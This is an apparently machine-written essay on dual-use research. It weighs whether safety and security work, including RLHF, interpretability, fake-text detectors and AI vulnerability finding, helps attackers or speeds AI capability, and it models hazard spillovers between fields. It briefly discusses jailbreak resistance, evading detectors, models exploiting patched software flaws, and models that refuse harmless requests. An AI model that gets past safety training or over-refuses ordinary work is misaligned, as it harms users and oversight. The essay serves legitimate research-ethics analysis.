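Some researchers who worry about misuse choose work meant to prevent harm, such as detecting fake text or training AI systems to behave well. This work may not stay defensive, because attackers can read what defenders publish, and a method that makes an AI system behave better may also make it more capable.

### When publishing helps attackers

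In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write plausible text. The company held back the larger versions at first, fearing that people would use them to mass-produce fake reviews, comments and news. It called the gradual release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security, where researchers who find a flaw tell the software's maker before they tell the public.

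OpenAI's critics also used arguments from computer security. Two master's students at Brown University replicated GPT-2 to show that a criminal could do the same, and one of them objected that security researchers often delay publication by only about a month. A University of Washington team built Grover, a model that writes fake news, and published the code because they thought defenders needed to study the attack.

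Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) asked in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* whether this comparison with software flaws holds. A publication helps attackers less if they would have obtained the knowledge anyway or cannot use it. Some results contain everything an attacker needs, while others are useless without money, equipment or more expertise. Defensive knowledge can also help attackers directly, for example when the design of a detector shows them how to avoid it.

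Defenders, too, gain little from a publication if they already had the knowledge or can't use it. Their gain also depends on how many people will start working on a defence, whether an effective one exists, and how easily it can reach everyone who needs it. The examples in the paper differ most in the last two respects:

| Published knowledge | Best defence | How the defence spreads |
|---|---|---|
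| A flaw in a program | A patch, often ready within weeks | Automatic updates |
| How to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key | Locks without a master key | Someone changes the locks in each building |
| How to imitate a person's voice | Detectors, or less trust in familiar voices | Monitoring of calls, or a change in everyone's habits |
| How to enrich uranium for bombs | Almost none | Not applicable |

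The case for publishing is strongest for software flaws, because a patch usually removes the flaw completely and attackers might well have found it themselves. Publishing a centrifuge design, by contrast, doesn't help anyone defend against nuclear weapons.

Shevlane and Dafoe think AI misuse often exploits weaknesses that are hard to remove. For example, criminals have used artificial speech to impersonate a chief executive on the phone. This worked because people recognise each other by voice, a habit too useful to give up. A detector might help, but a company would have to monitor calls to use it, and attackers can practise against it. When Grover's developers discarded the fake articles their own detector caught, the remaining ones were harder to detect.

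The paper tentatively concludes that publishing AI research will, on balance, make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases. It describes its analysis as preliminary and doesn't count actual attacks. But it does show that "defenders need to know" is a weak argument for publishing when defenders can do little with the knowledge.

They also reject the excuse that someone else will soon publish the same result, and say researchers should instead ask what they would want the whole field to do. That is a sensible basis for a conference's rules, but a student estimating how much harm they would personally cause still needs to consider replaceability. If a rival would publish the same result a month later, withholding it prevents at most a month of harm.

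### AI that finds software flaws

AI has changed some of the conditions that made software flaws a favourable case. If attackers and defenders can both use a model to look for flaws, keeping a flaw secret protects people for less time. Developers therefore have more reason to find and fix flaws quickly themselves.

Patches also protect users less completely than they used to. Claude Mythos Preview wrote its Firefox exploits for flaws that Mozilla had already fixed. An attacker could use such a model to work out what a newly published patch repairs, then attack people who haven't installed it. A browser that updates itself overnight is much safer from this than a hospital scanner that nobody has updated for years.

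*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) notes that systems that find vulnerabilities could strengthen both attack and defence, and that much depends on whether defences arrive before the abilities they counter. The rise in serious flaws that large organisations reported in May 2026 suggests that defenders are finding many more of them, though this protects nobody until someone repairs the flaws. Developers announce their repairs, but it is harder to tell how much attackers have gained because criminals rarely disclose what they find.

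A student who works on AI for security can therefore help defenders more by improving the repair of vulnerabilities than their discovery. Attackers gain little from tools that write and test patches or get them onto neglected devices, or from moving code to memory-safe languages.

### Training models on human feedback

Much AI safety research aims to make AI systems do what people want, rather than to stop attackers. The risk is that this research also makes the systems more capable, which is called a capability externality. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

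People can recognise helpful behaviour or a good backflip, even though both are hard to define with a formula. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of short clips of a system's behaviour and asked which they preferred. The system learned complex new behaviours from about an hour of a person's time.

OpenAI then applied the idea to GPT-3, its largest language model at the time. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe three steps:

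1. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to requests, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them.
2. The contractors ranked different answers to the same request. A second model, the reward model, learned to predict which answer people would prefer.
3. GPT-3 wrote new answers, the reward model scored them, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring answers more likely.

If the reward model gives two answers the scores r₁ and r₂, it predicts that people will prefer the first with probability

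1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂)))

Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a lead of one point means 73%.

The resulting model, InstructGPT, made up information about half as often as GPT-3 (21% against 41%) on tasks where the answer had to come from a supplied text. It also produced about 25% fewer toxic answers when asked to be respectful, though it was no less biased.

InstructGPT was also much more useful. People preferred its answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. They preferred a version with 1.3 billion weights to the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The two main training runs for the largest InstructGPT took less than 2% of the computing that GPT-3 needed.

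Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that following instructions better makes a model "easier to misuse". When told to be as biased as possible, their model, InstructGPT, produced more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size. GPT-3 could already do many of the same tasks if someone wrote the request carefully, so part of the gain went to people who lacked that skill. Under Shevlane and Dafoe's framework, such people would benefit most, because they are in a "Goldilocks zone" where they can apply a piece of knowledge but not discover it.

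OpenAI used RLHF again for ChatGPT, which came out in November 2022 and set off a race between Microsoft and Google. Paul Christiano, who helped invent RLHF, and Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed about how much it had sped up AI. In the discussion under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Habryka guessed that ChatGPT had led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, which he thought would bring powerful AI forward by 8 to 16 weeks. Christiano estimated that the release of ChatGPT would bring it forward by 1 to 4 weeks.

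They disagreed more about RLHF's share of the effect. Habryka put it at half or more, which would be at least 4 to 8 weeks. Christiano thought that training on examples of good conversations would have worked about as well, and that others would have developed RLHF anyway. Habryka later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved far worse in public than ChatGPT. An outsider guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF.

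All these figures are guesses, since nobody can check how 2022 would have gone without RLHF. But even Habryka's estimate is only months in total, shared among everyone who worked on the method. RLHF is also an unusually successful piece of safety research, so the typical project has probably had a much smaller effect.

### Induction heads

Interpretability researchers try to explain how AI models work inside. They discovered induction heads, parts of a language model that find an earlier appearance of the current word and predict that the word that came next before will come next again. If a story mentions "Ada Kowalski" and later "Ada", an induction head makes the model more likely to predict "Kowalski" next. Induction heads help a model learn from examples in its prompt, which is called in-context learning.

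*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), by researchers at Anthropic, measures in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th word fragment of a text than the 50th. The paper's safety reason for studying in-context learning is that it makes a model's behavior after reading a long text harder to anticipate.

The discovery was also useful to people designing new kinds of language model. Most models rely on attention, which compares every word with all the earlier ones and so needs a great deal of computation for long texts. *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022) presents a design that needs less. It tested possible replacements for attention by training small two-layer models on an induction-head task, in which a model has to recall what followed a special marker earlier in the text. A model that fails this simple test is unlikely to learn well from its prompt.

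*The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research* (Mckernon and Shovelain, 2023) quotes a report that two papers on improving AI capabilities cited the induction-heads work as a core motivation, and that those papers' authors confirmed this. This is stronger evidence of a spillover than an ordinary citation, which may be a courtesy.

This example doesn't show how large the spillover was. *Hungry Hungry Hippos* borrowed a way to test models rather than the design itself, and used a second memory test alongside it. The same progress might have come a little later without the borrowed test. Mckernon and Shovelain's other main example, DeepMind's Chinchilla paper, is weaker because it was research on building better models from the start. It worked out how large a model should be for a given amount of computing.

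### Measuring safety separately from ability

Stories about famous methods can't show how often safety research and general ability go together. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, looked for a pattern by testing 26 chat models on common safety benchmarks, or standard tests. They also gave each model a score for general ability, based on twelve tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics:

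ability of model i = w₁B(i,1) + w₂B(i,2) + … + w₁₂B(i,12)

B(i,j) is model i's result on test j, adjusted so that every test has the same average and spread. The weights w come from principal component analysis, which finds the combination on which the models differ most. This one number captured about 71% of the variation in the twelve results. Ren and colleagues then compared the models' ranking by ability with their ranking on each safety benchmark, where a higher score always means safer:

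| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers people would prefer | 78.7% |
| TAP | Resists attempts to get around its safety training | −42.8% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biology) | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

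Ordinary ability tests correlated with each other at 67.5% on average, so the safety benchmarks in the top half of the table were hardly distinct from them. Ren and colleagues found this problem in about half of the safety benchmarks. Such benchmarks make it easy for a company to present a gain in ability as a gain in safety, a practice they call "safetywashing".

The choice of formula can create the problem. A model is well calibrated if it is right 80% of the time when it says it is 80% sure. Researchers often measure this with the Brier score, where lower is better. For a model that always states the same confidence, one version of the score is

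(confidence − accuracy)² + accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

A model that assigns 60% confidence to its answers and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.24. A model that assigns 80% confidence and is right 90% of the time is less well calibrated but has a better score, 0.10, because it is more accurate. In language models, Brier scores had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while the part of the score that measures only calibration had a 20.1% correlation.

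These correlations show whether more capable models score better on safety, not whether safety research makes models more capable. To measure that second effect, the capability externality, researchers have to apply a safety method to a model and test its general ability before and after. Ouyang and colleagues made a similar comparison and found that InstructGPT did slightly worse than GPT-3 on some standard language tests, even though users found it far more helpful. So a test of general ability could miss gains in helpfulness, the kind that mattered most for RLHF.

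Later work gives more reason to doubt that "safety" is a single quantity. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) collected results for 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that benchmarks for the same aspect of safety often rank models quite differently. One popular test of social bias agreed more with reasoning tests than with other bias tests. Whether another AI model graded the answers was a better predictor of agreement between benchmarks than what the benchmarks were supposed to measure.

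Correlations based on a few models are also unreliable. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) compared benchmarks for AI agents. Among seven models, those better at recognising harmless behaviour seemed more willing to carry out harmful tasks (a correlation of −0.64), but the relationship disappeared with 18 models (+0.02). On one benchmark, a program that called everything unsafe would have outscored five of the 21 real models.

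*PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models choose to misuse dangerous tools, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general ability. That fits Ren and colleagues' finding that knowing what is right and doing it are separate. It suggests that research on how models behave is less likely to turn out to be ability research than research on what they know.

### Whether to avoid safety work that raises ability

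Some people think safety researchers should avoid work that makes AI more capable. One reason, given by Ren and colleagues, is that companies will solve a problem anyway if it shrinks as models improve, so safety researchers should work on problems that remain or get worse. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that if AI progresses twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study systems at each level of ability.

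This advice is hard to follow because researchers have trouble predicting which safety work will make models more capable. Ren and colleagues themselves found that plausible arguments poorly predicted which benchmarks would track ability. In 2022, few people would have guessed that a study of how models repeat names would help researchers design an alternative to attention that needs less compute.

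Other researchers accept small capability externalities because avoiding them would rule out much of the most useful work. A safety method protects people only if companies use it, and companies are reluctant to use methods that make their products worse. Ouyang and colleagues call such a loss an "alignment tax" and consider it good news that RLHF's is low. They also describe RLHF as a building block in several proposals for controlling AI systems more capable than people. Researchers who refused to work on RLHF could not have tested those proposals.

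But researchers can also accept harmful spillovers too early. Christiano conceded that most follow-up work on RLHF had needed much larger models than expected. Safety researchers could therefore have waited for others to develop the method and worked on something else in the meantime. He considered this the most compelling argument against the value of his own work.

Safety research that also makes AI more capable is harder to justify when the main worry is misuse than when it is loss of control, because a malicious user benefits from both the AI's obedience and its extra ability.

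### Critch's ratings

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, has argued that no technical advance in AI is safe in itself, because its effects depend on who uses it and how. An obedient AI will help a reckless company, and a truthful one will give accurate answers to someone planning harm.

In 2020 he rated ten research areas by how much they help "existential safety", meaning the prevention of harms from AI as bad as human extinction. He calls the scores, which are out of 10, entirely subjective. Six of the areas were:

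| Research area | Simplest setting | Helpfulness | Educational value | Neglect in 2015 / 2020 / 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference learning | One person, one AI | 1 | 4 | 5 / 1 / 0 |
| Agent foundations | No people, one AI | 3 | 8 | 9 / 8 / 7 |
| Interpretability | One person, one AI | 8 | 6 | 8 / 6 / 2 |
| Fairness | Many people, one AI | 6 | 5 | 7 / 3 / 2 |
| Computational social choice | Many people, one AI | 7 | 7 | 7 / 5 / 4 |
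| Accountability | Many people, many AIs | 8 | 3 | 8 / 7 / 5 |

The setting is the simplest social situation the research applies to. Helpfulness is the value of contributing to the area, and educational value is how much someone learns about extreme risks by studying it. Neglect is how much less attention the area receives than Critch thinks it deserves. The 2030 figures are forecasts. Agent foundations is the mathematical theory of decision-makers, and computational social choice studies algorithms for group decisions.

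Preference learning, which includes RLHF, scored only 1. Critch expected companies to use it mainly to build products and advertisements that people want to click on. He also thought that making AI better at following its user's wishes would speed up its release, leaving governments less time to agree on rules. ChatGPT's success two years later fits that forecast well.

He gave accountability an 8 because it could help governments and the public check what AI companies do. He compared those companies with drug companies, which need permission and outside inspections to work with dangerous viruses. He also gave interpretability an 8, partly because it could let organisations that rely on AI understand each other's systems. But he expected companies to use it to speed up their own development, and said he might become less enthusiastic if most of the work served commercial or military aims.

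Critch rated how much each area might help society govern AI, so the ratings can't be used directly to rank fields by misuse risk. Fairness research got a 6, for example, although a surveillance company has funded prizes for fairer face recognition. A fair algorithm can help society govern AI and also be used to monitor demonstrators.

His argument about social context is persuasive, but it doesn't make the choice of area pointless. If the effect of a result depends on its users, an area whose results mostly reach regulators will have different effects from one whose results mostly reach advertisers. His own scores range from 1 to 8. But users change, so a student relying on a score from 2020 would need to check who uses the research now.

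### Choosing within a defensive field

A student in a defensive field can still make their work less risky by choosing carefully what to study, whom to tell and what to release. In interpretability, Mckernon and Shovelain think it is safer to study an AI's values than its plans, because developers could use what they learn about its plans to make it plan better. They also prefer tools that explain models to people over tools that an AI could use to understand and improve itself. Detailed studies of one small model are less likely to help anyone build a better model.

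Nobody has tested these distinctions, and some are already becoming less clear. OpenAI has used GPT-4 to explain parts of GPT-2 to people, and a similar tool might help an AI improve its successor.

The effect of a finding also depends on who is told. Suppose the student finds a way to get past a model's safety training. If they tell the developer privately, the developer can try to fix it before many people know, whereas posting it online most helps people who could never have found it themselves. Private disclosure works less well for models with downloadable weights, because the developer can't change copies that people already have.

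A researcher can also publish some parts of a project and not others. According to Shevlane and Dafoe, a new scientific insight matters most to skilled groups that couldn't quite have reached it themselves. Code helps less skilled attackers, and trained weights help those who can't afford to train a model. The developer of a detector for fake text could describe the general method but give the detector only to social media companies, which would make it harder for criminals to test fake articles against it.

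Secrecy has drawbacks too, since outsiders can't check a secret detector and the public learns less about what AI laboratories are doing. Shevlane and Dafoe also warn against judging a paper's danger only by its current weaknesses. Some people dismissed the danger of GPT-2 because its text was hard to steer, but other researchers were soon working on that problem.

Even in RLHF, which Critch rated so low, a student has some choice. The same method can teach a model to follow any instruction or to refuse harmful ones, depending on which answers the contractors reward. Desai and colleagues found that models better at refusing harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones, which gives companies a reason to minimize refusals. A student who found a way to avoid this tradeoff could make models harder to misuse without making them less useful to everyone else.

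## How should fields be compared when spillovers are uncertain?

A student can't add up the evidence on languages, theory and defensive work, because citation shares, bug counts and benchmark scores are in different units. A small model can at least show which unknowns matter most. The illustrative model below uses hypothetical numbers, and nobody has measured the real ones.

### A model of direct and indirect hazard

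Take one unit of progress in a field, such as a typical year of one researcher's work. Its total hazard is its direct hazard plus, for each other field, the progress it causes there times that field's total hazard:

T(i) = h(i) + S(i,1)T(1) + S(i,2)T(2) + … + S(i,n)T(n)

- T(i) is the total hazard of field i, meaning the expected harm from one unit of progress once everything that follows from it is counted.
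- h(i) is the field's direct hazard per unit of progress.
- S(i,j) is the spillover from field i to field j, meaning how many units of progress in j come from one unit in i.
- n is the number of fields.

Because the right-hand side contains total hazards, long chains count too. For example, theory can help language researchers, whose tools then help attackers.

For all fields at once, the equation is T = h + ST, where T and h are lists of hazards and S is the table of spillovers. Solving it gives

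T = (I − S)⁻¹h

Here I is the identity matrix, with ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the exponent −1 means the inverse, the matrix equivalent of dividing. Adding up the chains by length, as h + Sh + S²h and so on, gives the same answer. Sh is the harm one step away, and S²h is the harm two steps away. The sum has a limit only if spillovers are small enough for the later terms to shrink.

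Liu and Ma use the same calculation for benefits. Their formula for dividing researchers among sectors starts with what consumers want from each sector and then adds the spillovers. It divides the spillovers by 1 + ρ/λ at each step from one field to the next, so those that take more steps count for less. Here ρ is how heavily society discounts the future, and λ is how quickly new research adds to a field's knowledge.

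Now suppose there are only three fields, including offensive security, the study of how to break into computer systems:

| Field | Direct hazard | Spillover to languages | Spillover to offensive security | Total hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming languages | 1 | – | 0.10 | 3 |
| Theory | 0 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.7 |
| Offensive security | 20 | 0 | – | 20 |

The total for languages is 1 + 0.10 × 20 = 3. Theory gets 0.10 × 3 = 0.3 through languages and 0.02 × 20 = 0.4 directly from offensive security, for a total of 0.7.

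If each step counted for 20% less because of delay, the total for languages would fall to 2.6 and the total for theory to about 0.53. Theory benefits more from the discount because all of its hazard is indirect. A student who expects AI to shorten the time from theorem to use should apply a smaller discount, which makes theory look a little worse.

### How wrong the numbers can be

Languages match offensive security only if their spillover to it reaches 0.95, since 1 + 0.95 × 20 = 20. A year of language research would have to produce almost a year's progress in breaking into computers. The ranking of languages above theory is much less certain. Theory overtakes languages once its spillover to offensive security passes 0.135, and at a spillover of 0.3, theory's total is 6.3, compared with 3 for languages.

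Uncertainty about spillovers is more likely to change the ranking of two fields when they are similarly safe. A student could misjudge a spillover by a factor of five and still be right that programming languages research is safer than offensive security, but would need far better evidence to choose between programming languages and theory.

Errors that affect every field alike are less likely to change the ranking. If AI doubled every spillover in the table, the totals would be 5 for languages, 1.8 for theory and 20 for offensive security, and the order would stay the same.

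Being unsure about one spillover doesn't by itself make a field more hazardous. The 0.10 for languages might be a firm estimate, or it might be the average of a 90% chance of 0.05 and a 10% chance of 0.55. The expected total is 3 either way. But uncertainty can raise the expected spillover through a longer chain if the same cause strengthens several links. Suppose two links are each equally likely to be 0.02 or 0.18. If they vary independently, the chain passes on an average of 0.01 units. If they are always high or low together, the average is 0.0164, or 64% more.

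The entries in the measured innovation network are shares of the borrowing field's citations, so they can't be used directly as spillovers per paper. Suppose offensive security produces 100 papers a year and owes a tenth of its progress to language research, which produces 1,000 papers a year. Those 1,000 papers cause 10 papers' worth of progress in offensive security, so the spillover is 0.01 per paper, not 0.10. A large field can therefore be an important source for attackers even though each of its papers contributes little.

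The model also holds spillovers fixed, although real spillovers change as fields grow. Liu and Ma show that a fixed network is a good approximation in their benefit formula for small changes to a steadily growing economy. One student's career is a small change, unless it includes the rare discovery that opens a new route between fields.

### Counting benefits

Suppose each unit of language research also prevents 5 units of harm, for example by making software memory-safe. If s is the spillover to offensive security, the net harm is 1 + 20s − 5. At a spillover of 0.10, the net harm is −2, so the research does more good than harm. This reverses if the spillover exceeds 0.2, only twice the original estimate.

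Once the benefit is included, language research would be as harmful as offensive security only if its spillover were 1.2. A student who only wants to pick the safer of these two fields can therefore tolerate large errors in the spillover estimate, but one who wants to know whether language research does any net good needs a more accurate estimate.

Benefits also spill over, so whether an indirect effect is good or bad depends on whether the receiving field does more good than harm. Counting theory's help to a useful field lowers theory's total from 0.7 to 0.2. Offensive security has benefits too, since developers repair many of the flaws that researchers find. If those repairs prevented 25 units of harm for every 20 that attackers caused, a larger spillover to offensive security would count in favour of languages. The history of fuzzing suggests that repairs can prevent more harm than attackers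 cause.

### Rare disasters

A small chance of an enormous harm can outweigh everything else in the table. Suppose language research, and no other field, carries a 1% chance per unit of a harm of 2,000. That adds 20 to its expected harm and brings its total before any benefit to 23, more than the total for offensive security. If the chance is 0.1%, the total is 5. Nobody has the evidence to tell those two probabilities apart, so the ranking would depend on a guess.

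A student should count a possible disaster against a field only if they can describe how that field's results would make it more likely. Scientists could do this for mirror bacteria, where the danger comes from a particular line of experiments. A student who worries that an attacker could hide a back door in a compiler that builds most of the world's software would have to explain why more programming language research makes this more likely, when verified compilers should make it less likely.

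A general worry that any research might end in disaster applies equally to every field. Adding 20 to each total for that worry gives 23 for languages, 20.7 for theory and 40 for offensive security, and the gaps between them stay the same. If the disaster would have to come through offensive security, the 20 belongs only in that field's direct hazard, which rises to 40. The totals are then 5 for languages and 1.3 for theory, so offensive security is still by far the worst choice.

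Some fields may be more prone to surprises than others, even if nobody can describe the surprises. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) offers a way to include outcomes that a person can't yet imagine. The value of an action is

ξv* + (1 − ξ)V

where ξ is the chance of such a surprise, v* is a guess at how good or bad surprises are on average, and V is the expected value of everything the person can foresee. Suppose surprises cause 50 units of harm on average, with a 10% chance in theory and a 2% chance in languages. Theory's expected harm becomes 5.6, compared with 3.9 for languages, which reverses their order. If surprises are good on average, the same calculation favours theory even more than before. Past surprises don't settle which is right, since number theory gave the world both secure banking and a way for criminals to hide their messages.

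### Whether unknown effects cancel out

In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman argued that people know too little about the distant consequences of their actions for consequences to guide their choices. One reply is that unknown good and bad effects cancel out, so a student can ignore the spillovers they can't foresee.

Greaves shows in *Cluelessness* that unpredictable effects don't literally cancel out. If many independent effects each add or subtract one unit at random, their sum tends to move further from zero as more are added. It is about 8 units from zero on average after 100 effects and about 80 after 10,000. The unknown consequences of a career could therefore easily outweigh the known ones.

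But unknown effects can still cancel in expectation. Helping an old woman across the road might, through a long chain of accidents, lead to the birth of a murderous dictator, but so might not helping her, and there is no reason to think either is more likely. Greaves concludes that such effects should make no difference to the choice. Similarly, a student needn't worry that a talk on type systems might delay somebody's train with terrible results, because a talk on geometry might do so too.

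This reasoning needs some principle for assigning equal probabilities, and philosophers disagree about whether one exists. If someone knows only that a book's cover is one colour, dividing the probability equally between "red" and "not red" gives red a 50% chance, while dividing it equally among ten colours gives red 10%. Greaves thinks the principle works in some cases even though nobody knows how to state it properly. *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference* (2004) argues that people need the principle to reason about practical choices, even though they can't defend it independently.

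The spillovers in this comparison are harder to dismiss. Greaves calls a case complex when there are reasons to expect large effects in both directions and no clear way to weigh them. Her example is a charity that distributes mosquito nets. The nets save children's lives, but they also affect population size, and that effect may be larger and could be good or bad. Compilers for AI are similar, because a student can't assume that the benefits of their medical uses equal the harms of their surveillance uses. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) rejects the distinction between simple and complex cases, which would make the problem worse than Greaves believes.

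She explores using a set of probability estimates instead of a single one. Suppose the probability of spillover to offensive security is between 0.02 and 0.3 for languages and between 0 and 0.3 for theory. The total is then between 1.4 and 7 for languages and between 0.14 and 6.7 for theory. Offensive security, at 20, is worse than both on every estimate.

Greaves considers a liberal rule, under which an option is acceptable unless some alternative is better on every estimate. This rule excludes offensive security and allows the student to choose either languages or theory. A stricter rule excludes an option if any alternative is better on even one estimate, which would exclude all three fields. The liberal rule is more useful here because it lets the student reject offensive security despite being clueless about how languages compare with theory.

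Someone who thought the spillover from languages could be as high as 1 could not draw even that conclusion. Such a high figure is unlikely between distant fields, because in the measured network most knowledge stays close to where it began, but the network is weaker evidence about neighbouring specialities.

*Clues for Consequentialists* also considers Lenman too pessimistic, because some patterns of action tend to have better consequences than others. A small tendency can outweigh a lot of random noise. Suppose each of 10,000 independent effects, all the same size, has a 51% chance of being good and a 49% chance of being bad. The expected result is a net 200 units of good, with random variation of typically about 100. A student with even weak evidence that a field leans towards defence may therefore have a good reason to join it, provided the evidence concerns a lasting tendency rather than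 one lucky result.

### Whether faster science is worth the risk

Students who avoid a field because its results spread widely also give up the good those results could do elsewhere. If science does far more good than harm overall, a student might do best to join the most influential field they can. Clancy (2023) weighs the benefits and harms of science as a whole in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*.

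His main worry is that small groups will learn to engineer deadly viruses. He assumes that this "time of perils" begins in about 15 years and that one more year of science brings it a year closer. In a simplified version, a parent can pause science for a year, and the child is born just as the danger begins. If science continues, the child faces one extra year with an added chance d of dying. The child's death would also prevent the grandchild's life, so the expected loss is 2d lifetimes.

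In return, the grandchild's lifetime wellbeing rises by 0.125% through higher income and 0.261% through better health. Science is worth continuing if d is below half the sum of these gains, or about 0.19% a year.

Clancy's full models also account for the delay before people benefit from science. In them, science takes 20 years to become technology, and the technology takes another 54 years to reach the average person. He also assumes that pausing science for a year would eventually reduce one year's economic growth from 1% to 0.75%, and that each year there is a 2% chance of the world changing too much for past trends to be useful. Under these assumptions, the break-even risk is 0.13% to 0.15% a year.

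Clancy took estimates of the real risk from a forecasting tournament. The answers of 14 biosecurity experts implied a risk of about 0.0385% a year. Those of up to 89 superforecasters, people with good records in short-term forecasting, implied 0.0021%. Both are well below the break-even level. His preferred estimate is that spending a dollar on science does about 60 times as much good as giving it to someone who earns $50,000 a year.

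Including human extinction makes the conclusion much weaker. The experts' forecasts imply a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 4,375, and the superforecasters' imply 1 in 625,000. On the experts' figure, pausing science is better if humanity's long-run future is worth more than about 100 to 500 years of the world's present wellbeing. On the superforecasters' figure, that future would have to be worth more than roughly 20,000 to 90,000 years.

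Clancy puts the chance that faster science isn't worth the extinction risk at about 6%. He gets this by multiplying three guesses:

- a 1 in 4 chance that the experts are right
- a 1 in 2 chance that the dangerous discoveries haven't already been made
- a 1 in 2 chance that faster science wouldn't also bring protection sooner

He trusts the superforecasters more partly because the people who feared AI most also gave much higher odds of disasters such as asteroid strikes, which suggests they are pessimistic in general. In an earlier study, experts' forecasts added up to between 1.2 and 5.4 biological attacks from 2013 to 2022, and apparently only one took place. These are reasonable arguments, but one decade of attacks is little evidence about extinction, and a 6% chance is large when humanity's whole future could be lost.

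How much weight to give such a loss depends partly on values. Clancy reviews a model by the economist Charles Jones in which AI raises economic growth from 2% to 10% a year, with a 1% yearly chance of killing everyone. If doubling their wealth always adds the same amount to people's wellbeing, people should run the AI for 40 years and accept a one in three chance of extinction. If wellbeing has an upper limit, they should stop after four or five years.

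Some fields may still not be worth speeding up. Suppose one field provided a tenth of the benefits of science but brought the time of perils forward by the full year on its own. In the parent's calculation, its break-even risk would be 0.019%, half the experts' estimate of the real risk but about nine times the superforecasters'. The other fields would provide nine-tenths of the benefits without the danger. Clancy makes an exception for unusually risky areas, such as research that makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them.

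The mathematician John von Neumann, whom Clancy quotes, wrote in 1955 that "it is never possible to separate the lions from the lambs", and predicted that any division of subjects into useful and harmful would break down within a decade. The innovation network has been too stable for his prediction to be true of broad fields. He may have been right about neighbouring subjects, which are also the hardest for a student to choose between. But as Clancy points out, a delay of even a few years could be valuable if AI is about to change what defenders can do.

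### Waiting and keeping options open

Better information is valuable only if it could change the student's choice. In the earlier example of languages with their defensive benefit, the alternative might be a field with no net effect. There is an 80% chance that the spillover to offensive security is 0.02 and each year of language research does 3.6 units of net good. There is a 20% chance that the spillover is 0.42 and each year does 4.4 units of net harm. The average is 2 units of net good a year, so a student who had to choose now should choose language research.

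If the student knew the true spillover, they could join only in the good case, and the expected good would rise to 0.8 × 3.6 = 2.88 units a year. Suppose the answer becomes clear after five years of a 40-year career:

| Plan | Expected good over 40 years |
|---|---|
| Join now and never leave | 80 |
| Wait five years, then decide | 100.8 |
| Join now and leave after five years if the news is bad | 110.8 |

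The ability to leave is worth 30.8 units here, before subtracting any losses from moving. It is worth nothing if the student learns only whether the spillover is 0.05 or 0.15, because languages do net good in both cases.

The case for joining a field and watching for signs of danger holds only when early harm is limited. If the danger is a pandemic, the first clear sign might be the pandemic itself. A student can still keep some options open by publishing in stages, since they can release code or data later but can't take them back once released.

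Waiting may also teach people nothing. In a model by Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, people learn whether a technology is harmful mainly by using it. If μ is the initial chance that it is harmful and I is the share of the economy that uses it, the chance after a period without visible harm is

μ(1 − I) / [μ(1 − I) + 1 − μ]

If the initial chance is 20% and half the economy uses the technology, the chance falls to about 11%. If nobody uses it, the chance stays at 20%.

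Gans also finds that putting more researchers on the leading technology is sometimes better protection than spreading them across different ones. They would work on it until it is good enough to be worth using even if it turns out to be harmful. Early bans can therefore have serious drawbacks, and making firms pay for harm afterwards often works better. But he assumes that the harm is at most twice the gain from one step of innovation and that society can still change course after seeing it. His argument therefore applies much better to a biased hiring program than to an engineered virus.

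Nuclear power, one of Gans's examples, fits the Collingridge dilemma. The choice of light-water reactors for submarines led companies to develop the same design for power stations. Other designs fell behind, including heavy-water reactors, which were probably safer. Clancy's review describes the same problem in a climate model by Daron Acemoglu and colleagues, in which researchers keep improving fossil fuel technology because its market is larger. The longer a government waits to support clean energy, the more it costs to catch up. A student who could build a safer substitute therefore has a reason to start early, even while its benefits are uncertain.

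Sometimes it is also worth accepting a worse option for a while to learn from it. In *Unintended Consequences*, a forward-looking person may do this to find out what causes what, because the knowledge improves later decisions. For example, a doctoral student in programming languages could spend a summer with a team that investigates computer break-ins at hospitals. The thesis would take longer, but the student would see which research tools attackers use while it was still fairly easy to change topic.

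## Does moving researchers to safer fields work, and what does it cost?

Joining a field is less risky for a researcher who can leave if it turns out to be dangerous. The option to leave is less valuable if researchers do weaker work after they move, and leaving prevents little harm if someone else takes over the work.

### The pivot penalty

Hill and colleagues (2025), in *The pivot penalty in research*, used 25.8 million papers to measure what happens when researchers change topics. They compared the journals that each new paper cites with the journals its author had cited before. If r lists how often the new paper cites each journal, and R does the same for the author's earlier papers, then

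pivot size = 1 − (r · R) / (|r| × |R|)

The pivot size is 0 when the mix of journals stays the same and 1 when the two lists have no journal in common. For example, a researcher's earlier papers might cite vision journals 8 times and machine-learning journals 6 times, while their new paper cites machine-learning journals 6 times and programming-language journals 8 times. Only machine learning appears in both lists, so r · R = 6 × 6 = 36. Each list has a vector length of √(8² + 6²) = 10, so the pivot size is 1 − 36/(10 × 10) = 0.64.

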